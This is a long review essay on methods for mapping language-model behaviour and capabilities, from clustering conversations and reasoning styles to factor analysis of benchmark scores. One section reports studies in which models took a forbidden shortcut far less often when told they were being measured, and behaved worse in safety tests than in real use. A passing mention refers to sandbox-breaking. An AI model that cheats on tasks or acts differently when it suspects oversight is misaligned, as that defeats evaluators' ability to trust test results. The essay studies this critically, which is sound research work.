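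Suppose a model apologizes every time a user complains and never otherwise, but the labelling model mentions each complaint and each apology only half the time. Then only half of the transcripts with a listed complaint will also have a listed apology, and vice versa. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 even though the behaviour is perfectly predictable. A labeller can hardly miss that a response is in Portuguese, which may partly explain why that feature did so well. Labelling the same transcripts twice would show how much of the failure comes from omissions and how much from Gemini being hard to predict.

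The researchers call the work preliminary and did not compare it with other methods. They consider its features clearer and higher-level than those taken from a model's activations, but say that the method takes more compute and that its features can't be used to steer a model because they have no link to its internal workings. Features from activations can also describe behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models.

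### Styles of reasoning

The reasoning that models write before they answer is a natural place to look for habits. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read the reasoning of three open models on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, and to propose ways the reasoning could vary. Each proposal was a pair of opposites, such as top-down and bottom-up reasoning. They collected 4,057 pairs and clustered them into six dimensions, including the scope of the approach and how the model verifies its work. A language model then assigned each response to one side of each dimension.

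This last step labels every response either top-down or bottom-up, even though a response that solves a problem in two lines may be neither.

People judged the results reasonable in 92–97% of cases, against 51% for an analysis using four behaviours earlier researchers defined by hand (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal). Four annotators each read 25 responses, with no overlap, so agreement between them can't be measured. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) compares its own taxonomy of reasoning with the same four behaviours by how accurately each classifies reasoning traces. That measure doesn't depend on whether an analysis sounds plausible.

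Lee and colleagues then tested whether the styles affect accuracy. They identified which styles went with correct answers and told the models to use those styles on questions the models had got wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and to 81.0% when a classifier chose the style for each question.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the models retried only the questions they had failed and kept their correct answers, so the score could not fall. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing at random on the failed 27.3% would have corrected about a quarter of them and raised the score to 79.5%. Someone using a model in practice also wouldn't know which answers to retry. Lee and colleagues included retries with randomly chosen styles, and only an advantage over those would show that the choice of style matters.

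Their training experiment is more convincing evidence that the styles are real tendencies. They trained models on data that differed either in subject or in format, and measured the change in reasoning style with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Changing the subject, for instance from mathematics to common sense, had little effect, with *d* below 0.2. Changing the format from multiple choice to free-form answers gave values of up to 1.5. Models trained on multiple choice wrote concise reasoning that surveyed the options, while those trained on free-form answers followed one long chain of reasoning and checked it often. Such a large difference between the two effects is unlikely to be an accident of clustering. But the styles describe what the models write, which may differ from how they reach their answers.

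### Why a frequency map is not an ability map

Suppose a map made from a million conversations has no category for composing crosswords in Finnish. Perhaps nobody asked for one, or people asked and the model declined, or it tried and did so badly that the labelling model labelled the result a word list. The map would look the same in all three cases. An evaluator can rule out the first by asking for a Finnish crossword, but a refusal would leave the other two open, since a model can decline a task whether or not it could do it.

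Two of Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Fable has stricter safeguards, which block high-risk requests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), so a map of its conversations would show very little of this work. That would be weak evidence about what the underlying model can do, since Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in Anthropic's own test. When the safeguards block a cybersecurity request, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers it, so a map that attributed every reply to Fable would partly describe Opus.

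A high frequency also doesn't show ability. Huang and colleagues found "accuracy" among Claude's values in 5.3% of conversations. Claude appeared to care about being accurate in those conversations, but it may still have got the facts wrong.

Privacy rules can also remove behaviours from a map. Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts. This protects users, but it would also remove a dangerous behaviour that only three people had triggered.

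### The same model with different users

A frequency map can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose model A asks a clarifying question before answering in 10% of coding chats and 60% of chats about relationships. In March, most of its users are programmers. By June, many more people are using it for relationship advice. In September, the company replaces it with model B, and the mix of users stays as it was in June.

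| | Coding chats | With a clarifying question | Relationship chats | With a clarifying question | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, March | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 20% |
| Model A, June | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 360 (60%) | 40% |
| Model B, September | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 32% |

The behaviour appears to double between March and June, though model A has not changed. Comparing March with September is more misleading, because model B seems to ask more questions than model A did in March (32% against 20%) even though it asks fewer in both kinds of chat.

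The usual correction is to calculate each model's rate for the same mix of chats. With March's 800 coding chats and 200 relationship chats, model B would ask a question in 40 + 100 = 140 chats, or 14%. This only corrects for differences that the evaluator has recorded. If the relationship chats in September were also about messier relationships, the comparison would still be unfair. Giving both models the same prompts is safer.

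Real collections of chats do differ in this way. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on Claude's conversations and on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three, but WildChat had many requests for prompts for image generators, and LMSYS had more users who were explicitly testing what a model could or would do. A map made from LMSYS would presumably contain more refusals, whichever model had answered.

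Claude's values also depend heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude's values depend on the user's values too. When Claude supported the values a user had expressed, it showed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases. The labelling may account for some of this match, since the labelling model searched for places where Claude endorsed what the user valued. Either way, a list of Claude's most common values partly reflects who was using it that week.

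The categories can change as well as the percentages. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to tests of how well models follow instructions, they found a new dimension for understanding the user, and on safety tests they found one for whether the model put caution first. They present this as a strength because the analysis adapts to the task, but it also means that two maps with different categories may come from the same model.

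### Evidence that suits a behaviour

Since there is no right answer to compare a behaviour with, the first requirement is that *independent raters agree* about when it occurs. Raw percentages can flatter this agreement when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two raters read 1,000 responses and each marks 100 as "condescending". If they agree on 90% of the responses, that sounds good. But two raters who each marked 100 at random would agree on about 82%, mostly because both left the same responses unmarked. Cohen's kappa is a score that allows for this:

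$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, when one rater marked a response as condescending, the other agreed only half the time. The raters' mistakes also need to be independent. Two copies of the same language model may agree because they make the same mistakes, so it is better to use people or models from different developers.

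The category should then *recur in new transcripts*, preferably from other weeks and users. Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis on conversations with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got very similar results. This suggests that the method is stable, but it isn't strong evidence that the two models have the same tendencies, because the labelling method was the same and similar users may have been asking for similar things.

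Changing the prompts can separate the model's behaviour from its users' behaviour, which repeated transcripts can't do. In the example above, the claim should be that model A tends to ask a question first when someone wants relationship advice. An evaluator can test this by writing new requests for such advice and varying the length, the language or how upset the person sounds. If the rate stays near 60% until the requests stop being about relationships, the category describes the model well. If it drops to 10% whenever the request is detailed, the model was responding to vagueness, and the relationship questions happened to be vague.

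The Gemini project's researchers suggest a more general test. They would write a long report on a model's behaviour, give it to a second language model, and ask that model to predict how the first would respond to any prompt. They could then compare discovery methods by how accurate the predictions from each method's report were.

### When the model suspects a test

Changed prompts have their own drawback, because the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's own investigations found that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the most aware of being tested among its recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored how far suspicion of a test had influenced its choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts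 for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. This comparison used only one added line and one task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to change an estimate of how often the model cheats.

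*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved it substantially in the other.

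This may explain peralice's result. The added line revealed to Fable 5.2 that it was in a test, and also that the test measured behaviour, which comes close to giving away the test's purpose. The second detail may have caused most of the effect. An evaluator could test this by comparing that line with one that mentions a benchmark but no purpose, and another that describes the benchmark as a measure of speed.

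Maps made from ordinary conversations are less exposed to this problem, because most users aren't running tests. But Huang and colleagues point out that their method needs a large amount of real use, so it can't describe a model before its release. At that stage, developers have only tests to rely on. The best they can do is check after release how closely the model's behaviour in those tests matched its behaviour with real users, as OpenAI has begun to do.

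## How many separate skills do test scores reveal?

Factor analysis uses only a table of models and their test scores, unlike methods that group questions or conversations by their wording. It finds groups of tests on which the same models tend to do well. Psychologists have applied it to people's test results for more than a century. Different researchers have applied it to language models and found one general ability, three skills, or eight. They disagree partly because they chose different models and tests, but two people can also get different skills from the same table.

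### From scores to factors

Researchers estimate how many separate skills a set of tests measures from the correlation between each pair of tests. For language models, these correlations are nearly always positive. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations were positive, averaging 0.73. The average for tests of human abilities is typically 0.45 to 0.50.

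A *latent factor* is an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. First, researchers rescale every test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Factor analysis then treats the score of model *i* on test *j* as a sum:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}\theta_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jC}\theta_{iC} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_{i1}$ is how much of the first factor the model has, and the *loading* $\lambda_{j1}$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor. There are *C* factors. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, covers everything specific to the test, including luck.

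Suppose there is only one factor, and a geometry test loads 0.9 on it and an essay test 0.6. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in geometry scores, and the other 19% is specific to the geometry test. The correlation between the two tests should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With several uncorrelated factors, one adds up the squares or products for each factor. In practice researchers know only the correlations, so the program searches for loadings that reproduce them as closely as possible.

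Principal component analysis (PCA), a similar method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each. Suppose five tests all load 0.7 on one factor and have nothing else in common. The factor explains 49% of the variance, but the first principal component explains 59% because it also includes some of the test-specific variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

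Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. *Kaiser's rule* keeps those that explain more variance than one test would on its own. *Parallel analysis* keeps those that explain more variance than the factors in random data with the same number of models and tests. Other rules stop adding factors when another would improve the fit too little, or when the factors together explain a chosen share of the variance. These rules can give quite different numbers of factors.

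### One set of correlations, two sets of skills

Even with the number settled, the data don't determine what the factors are. These invented loadings describe four tests in two ways:

| Test | General ability | Calculating versus reading | Calculating | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Physics | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Summaries | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
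| Stories | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The first description uses the first two columns of loadings. In it, every test depends equally on a general ability, and a second factor separates models that are better at calculating from models that are better at reading. The second description has two unrelated skills and no general ability. Both imply exactly the same correlations, such as 0.69 between algebra and physics and 0.24 between algebra and stories, so we cannot use scores on these four tests to choose between them.

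Statisticians call the move from one description to the other a *rotation*, because it turns the axes of a graph, here by 45 degrees. They usually pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret. A popular one, Varimax, favors factors that each have a few large loadings and many small ones, so here it would give calculating and reading. Varimax tends to break up a general factor even if there is one. Other rotations let the factors correlate, so a general ability may show up as a correlation between skills.

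The factors start out unnamed, and researchers label each one by looking at which tests load most strongly on it. As in clustering, a good label can make an arbitrary group look real.

### Why the answers differ

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight skills. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used PCA instead and found one dominant component and a small second one.

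| Analysis | Models | Tests | Choice of number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a revised model | A general factor (66% of variance) and a weaker one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
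| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Parallel analysis | One component (about half of variance) and a borderline second |

The choice of tests limits which factors can appear, because a factor can appear only if several tests measure something in common. Burnell and colleagues included three tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. These tests define the language modelling factor, and the other analyses had few similar tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests are parts of a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and scores on parts of the same exam tend to rise together, whatever the subject. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

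The *choice of models* matters too, because in a sample that runs from tiny old models to large new ones, some models are better at everything, which raises all the correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran PCA on the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance. Adjusting the scores for each model's release date reduced this to 77%. Differences in model size may also explain some of the general factor.

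Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since models began to specialize in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later figure comes from four models, and if four models had random scores, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance. Krakauer says such a small sample can't confirm the change.

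Finally, the *method* can determine the answer in advance. Maimon and colleagues used Varimax and required their factors to be uncorrelated, so a general factor was unlikely to appear. Ilić and Gignac's final model has a general factor built into it. They first planned four factors under a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, which fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor, the knowledge and reading factor, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests, which fitted well. Because they adjusted this model to the data, it would be worth testing on a new set of language models. They got similar results with two larger samples from the same leaderboard, but those overlapped with the first.

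Scores can have a large common part and several smaller patterns. Whether a researcher reports "one ability" or "eight skills" depends on which of these the method emphasizes, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

### Factors that depend on two models

Burnell and colleagues' results show that one or two models can produce a factor. Among the 29 models, all from March 2023 or earlier, two versions of the largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On the language modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and alone accounts for 56% of the variance.

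The reasoning factor could still be real, since the two large models may have been the first in the sample that could reason well. But anything else that set them apart would produce the same factor. The tests that load most strongly on it are TruthfulQA (1.03) and BBQ (1.01), slightly ahead of school mathematics (0.96). (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests whether it relies on social stereotypes. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models need to reason in order to resist a tempting wrong answer. Another possibility is that OpenAI had trained the two large models with human feedback, which made them better at mathematics and at avoiding falsehoods and stereotypes.

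The three-factor model also fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on one standard measure of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again got three similar factors. The factors are therefore less likely to be an accident of the first method, but they could still be an accident of the sample, because both analyses used the same 29 models.

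### Eight skills from 44 tests

Maimon and colleagues had the most varied set of tests and did the most to check their factors. They ran 60 models on 44 tests, with three differently worded prompts for each test, and had language models suggest names for the factors. They also compared each factor with voters' ratings on Chatbot Arena for the 13 models that were rated there.

| Factor | Example of a test | Largest loading | Correlation with Arena |
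|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting paraphrases | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Entailment and bias | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.92 | −0.81 |
| Long-document comprehension | Answering questions about a document | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Truthful instruction following | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Specialized knowledge | Medical exam questions | 0.84 | 0.65 |
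| Social and ethical judgement | Rating toxic comments | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Precision and fidelity | Summarizing a long text faithfully | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Difficult science questions | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Some of the groupings plausibly combine tests that differ in topic and format. For instance, a test of faithful summarizing and a test of mathematics both load on precision and fidelity, perhaps because a small mistake spoils the answer in each. A method that sorted tests by their wording would probably not group these two together.

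Two of the eight factors, however, truthful instruction following and social and ethical judgement, have no strong loadings and could easily be noise. The strongest loading for truthful instruction following is 0.33, which means it explains 11% of the variance in the test most closely tied to it. For social and ethical judgement, the figure is 14%. If one gave each of 60 models a random number and correlated those numbers with 44 unrelated tests, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.31. Chance correlations could be higher here, because the 60 models come from only 24 families and models from the same family often have similar strengths. With 24 independent models, the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.5.

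The factor for truthful instruction following may also depend largely on one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on it, and that one score accounts for nearly half of the variance in the factor's scores.

The name "social and ethical judgement" is doubtful as well. The toxic-comment test has the largest loading, but MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects, is close behind at 0.33. A collection of mixed puzzles and a test of news summaries load at −0.35 and −0.34. Reversing all of a factor's signs leaves the fit unchanged, so one could equally call this factor "news summaries and puzzles".

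### What the stability tests can detect

Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, each time leaving out 30% of the models. They compared each result with the original by measuring the angle between the two sets of factors. An angle of 0° is a perfect match, and they count anything up to 25° as close. The angles stayed below 14°. When they left out one test at a time, the angles never exceeded 2.4°.

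These figures suggest that the eight dimensions as a whole don't depend on any one test or a small group of models. The figures are much weaker evidence for the eight named skills, because Maimon and colleagues rotated each new set of factors to match the original as closely as possible before measuring the angles. Under this comparison, the two descriptions of the four invented tests above would count as identical, even though only one includes a general ability. A stricter check would be to run Varimax separately on each sample and see whether the same skills appear.

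Every smaller sample was part of the original one, which makes agreement more likely. The paper's appendix describes a harder test on a different leaderboard, for programs that turn text into embeddings. The researchers repeatedly split these programs into groups of 80% and 20% and analysed each group separately. The first three of six factors matched well, but the fifth and sixth each differed by more than 70° between the two groups. Running the same test on the language models would help show which of the eight factors are real.

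The factors may also partly reflect the form of the answer. Maimon and colleagues report that tests with fixed options mostly load on general language understanding, entailment and bias, or social judgement. Tests that require written answers, which were graded by the language model DeepSeek-R1, mostly load on document comprehension, instruction following, or precision. This resembles the earlier example, where multiple-choice scores on ratios and history agreed more closely than scores on two tests of ratios.

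Format might also explain the strangest number in the table, the −0.81 for entailment and bias. The best models on this factor include Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala-7B, both small and old. Maimon and colleagues suggest that voters on Chatbot Arena dislike cautious, formal answers. That could explain why a careful model is unpopular, but not why the models that voters preferred got more entailment questions wrong. Those models may have answered in the wrong format. The researchers kept a model in the study if at least half of its outputs were valid, so a model could lose many points for format alone. Reading a few dozen of the wrong answers would probably show whether this happened.

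### Does the skill map predict anything better?

The average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the Chatbot Arena ratings, while a plain average of the test scores had a correlation of about 0.86. With 13 models, the difference could be due to chance, but the comparison gives no sign that the skill scores capture what voters want better than the plain average does.

Maimon and colleagues reply that the plain average does well because of a few tests that happen to suit Arena. One of them, whose questions require facts from two articles, had a correlation of 0.97 with Arena on its own. It was picked as the best of 44 after the results were known, so it would probably do worse with other models. They add that voters reward fluency more than precision, so a skill can matter without affecting votes. Both points are reasonable, but if we accept them, a high correlation with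 Arena can't count in favour of the factors either.

The average of the eight skills is also hard to interpret, because it gives the two weakest factors as much weight as the strongest and changes if someone reverses the sign of a factor. The same problem undermines a comparison with PCA, where the average of the eight components correlated only weakly with Arena (0.28). Principal components after the first usually have both positive and negative weights, so their signs are arbitrary, which makes their average arbitrary too.

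Predicting held-out scores is a better test. In one experiment, Maimon and colleagues took 20 models in turn, estimated each model's eight skills from its scores on 12 tests, and used those estimates to reconstruct all 44 of its scores. In another, they ran 12 models on a test the analysis had not included and predicted the scores of the other 48 models. For tests similar to the rest, the predicted and actual scores had an average correlation above 0.85. Such predictions could save a developer a lot of testing. They don't show that there are eight skills, because a single general factor might predict almost as well, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

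Maimon and colleagues built the map from 48 earlier models. Its predictions had an average error of 0.10 on those models but between 0.32 and 0.42 on newer ones. They conclude that the newer models have the same skills at different levels. But we would also expect errors this large if the skills themselves had changed, or if the map had fitted quirks of the earlier models.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index covers more recent models than these and gives each one a single score for general capability. Epoch AI calculates the scores from 41 benchmarks, but a model doesn't need results on all of them. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, their results show which benchmark is harder, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder ones. The index can therefore compare a current model with one from years ago, even if they have few benchmarks in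 common.

A single score summarizes the data well only if benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. To check, Epoch AI ran PCA on the scores behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weights of similar size to its main benchmarks, from hard science questions to programming, so it looks like general capability. The second was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. These were its largest weights:

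| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

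The post's author first interpreted this component as being good at working independently but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who looked at it said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were all from OpenAI, so the component could equally be described as a lack of traits typical of OpenAI's models.

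The component may reflect what a company chose to work on rather than a skill. Operating a computer and doing office work probably require some of the same abilities, but nothing about them obviously makes a model worse at watching videos. The negative weights make more sense if Anthropic trained Claude heavily for one kind of task and less for the others, which is how Epoch AI interprets them.

Epoch AI might have strengthened the pattern by filling in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. If a Claude model's missing scores are filled in from other Claude models, Claude models will look more alike than they are. Repeating the analysis on a smaller table with no missing scores would show how large this effect is.

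Epoch AI uses the second component to compare two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, which rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers a family of models that is strong only where its developer focused to be some evidence for the contingent world, but not very strong evidence.

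Part of the pattern appears to have lasted. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. On the general index, GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164. OpenAI's relative strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in practical computer work fit the older component. But the two separate indices don't cover vision, which had some of the largest negative weights, and only a new PCA on current models could show whether all these differences still go together.

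The gaps are also small compared with changes in the index itself. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 a general score of 166, two points higher than Lee reports.

### Four axes, with some help

In summer 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index from one dimension to four because they wanted to include people. Most people do nearly perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models together correctly.

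Their model gives each person or language model four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

$$c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1} + \lambda_{j2}\theta_{i2} + \lambda_{j3}\theta_{i3} + \lambda_{j4}\theta_{i4} - b_j)}}$$

where $c_j$ is the score from guessing and $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The rest is much like factor analysis, except that the S-shaped curve keeps scores between the guessing level and 100%. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the model adds them together.

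The researchers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question answering. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis. This is some of the best evidence that benchmark scores contain more than one dimension, although the people in the data probably account for part of the improvement.

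It is weaker evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the table had any scores, and repeated runs on the same data produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people and some older models differently. When the researchers used three axes instead of four, the runs still disagreed under both assumptions.

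The legacy axis looks like a product of timing. It consists mainly of older tests that are now largely too easy for current models, and nobody had run the eight tests that define it best on any model released after mid-2024. None of the other axes shows a Claude-like pattern, but this method couldn't have found one because it allows only positive loadings, so no axis can weight computer use positively and vision negatively.

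### Two models that tie on the index

If general capability were all that mattered, two models with the same index score should be about equally useful. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, with people grading the results. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

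A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a large gap between their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. Neither model completed any task to the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The gap favours Claude on practical work, as expected from the second component. But Fable 5.1 should then also have led in October, and it did not. If the second round used about as many tasks as the first, large differences on four or five of them could account for the whole 17 points. Testing more tasks of each kind would show whether Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general or at a few of the things Epoch AI's staff happen to do.

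## Is the general factor a skill or a by-product of model size?

Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, and so did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where it accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Such results show that scores rise and fall together, but they do not explain why.

Krakauer distinguishes two claims about general intelligence. The statistical claim is that one number summarizes the scores well. The causal claim is that a single ability produces them. The statistical claim has good support, but the scores could rise together for several reasons:

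- *A general ability.* Some capacity, such as reasoning, helps with every test, and some models have more of it.
- *Size and training.* Larger models, and models with more training, do better at almost everything.
- *Shared ancestry.* Many models are modified copies of a few originals and inherit their strengths and weaknesses.
- *Overlap between tests.* Tests with different names need many of the same small abilities, such as giving an answer in the right format.

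Several of these could be true at once. In particular, the general factor could reflect both model size and general ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, reading and arithmetic scores rise together largely because older children are better at both. Age isn't a skill, but older children are more able. To test whether age fully explains the correlation, one could check whether better readers are still better at arithmetic among children of the same age.

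### Comparing models of the same size

Kearns did something similar with language models in a master's thesis he posted online in February 2026. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed to submissions in March 2025. They ranged in size from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

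His starting point was the logistic item curve, a single-ability version of the S-shaped curve in the four-axis model. Psychologists use it to relate a person's ability θ to the chance of answering question *i* correctly:

$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

As before, $c_i$ allows for guessing and $\beta_i$ for difficulty, while $\alpha_i$ sets how steeply the curve rises. On a question with four options and $\alpha_i = 1$, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. This chance rises to 80% with one more unit of ability and falls to 45% with one less.

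Kearns applied this curve to whole subtasks and first used the logarithm of a model's parameter count in place of its ability. Size explained 52% of the variance in "Ruin names", a task about spotting a funny misspelling, but only 12% in "Web of lies", a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. He then took the difference between each model's actual score and the score the curve predicted for its size, and correlated these differences across subtasks. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

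The standard formula for a correlation between two tests with size *s* held constant shows why it didn't fall further:

$$r_{12\cdot s} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1s}\,r_{2s}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1s}^2)(1 - r_{2s}^2)}}$$

Suppose size explains 30% of the variance in each of two subtasks, which is near the middle of Kearns's range. Size alone would make them correlate at 0.30. If their actual correlation is 0.64, the correlation among models of equal size is (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.49.

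Size explains part of the general factor, but a lot remains. An average correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find between tests of human abilities, and such correlations led them to propose a general intelligence. Kearns similarly found that the largest dimension in the data explained about 62% of the variance before he removed the effect of size and 49% afterwards.

### Is the general factor illusory?

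Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is "illusory" and best explained as a proxy for size. His evidence comes from what he calls the structured capabilities model, in which size feeds several capabilities and these feed the scores. Model *j*, with $n_j$ parameters, has this much of capability *k*:

$$\theta_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}$$

The weight $w_k$ is how strongly size affects the capability, and $u_{jk}$ is whatever size doesn't explain. The model's score on subtask *i* is then

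$$B_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + \exp\left[-\alpha_i\left(\sum_k L_{ik}\theta_{jk} + e_{ij} - \beta_i\right)\right]}$$

where $L_{ik}$ is the subtask's loading on the capability and $e_{ij}$ is error specific to that subtask.

Kearns's software could fit only straight lines, so he straightened the curve first by replacing each score with

$$B'_{ij} = \beta_i + \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\log\frac{B_{ij} - c_i}{1 - B_{ij}}$$

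This stretches the scale near its ends. On a subtask with two options, the logarithm is 0 for a score of 75%, 2.2 for 95% and 3.2 for 98%. Going from 95% to 98% therefore counts for almost half as much as going from 75% to 95%.

He fitted five-factor versions with and without the straightened scores, and with and without the size term. The last column measures misfit, so lower is better.

| Scores | Size term | Shared variance explained by the largest factors | Misfit (RMSEA) |
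|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Straightened | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Straightened | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The middle row shows that the dominant factor broke up when Kearns straightened the scores, before he added the size term. Adding size then changed almost nothing and made the fit slightly worse. Kearns credits the size term with showing that the factor was an illusion, but he bases this on comparing the first row with the last, which differ in both the straightening and the size term.

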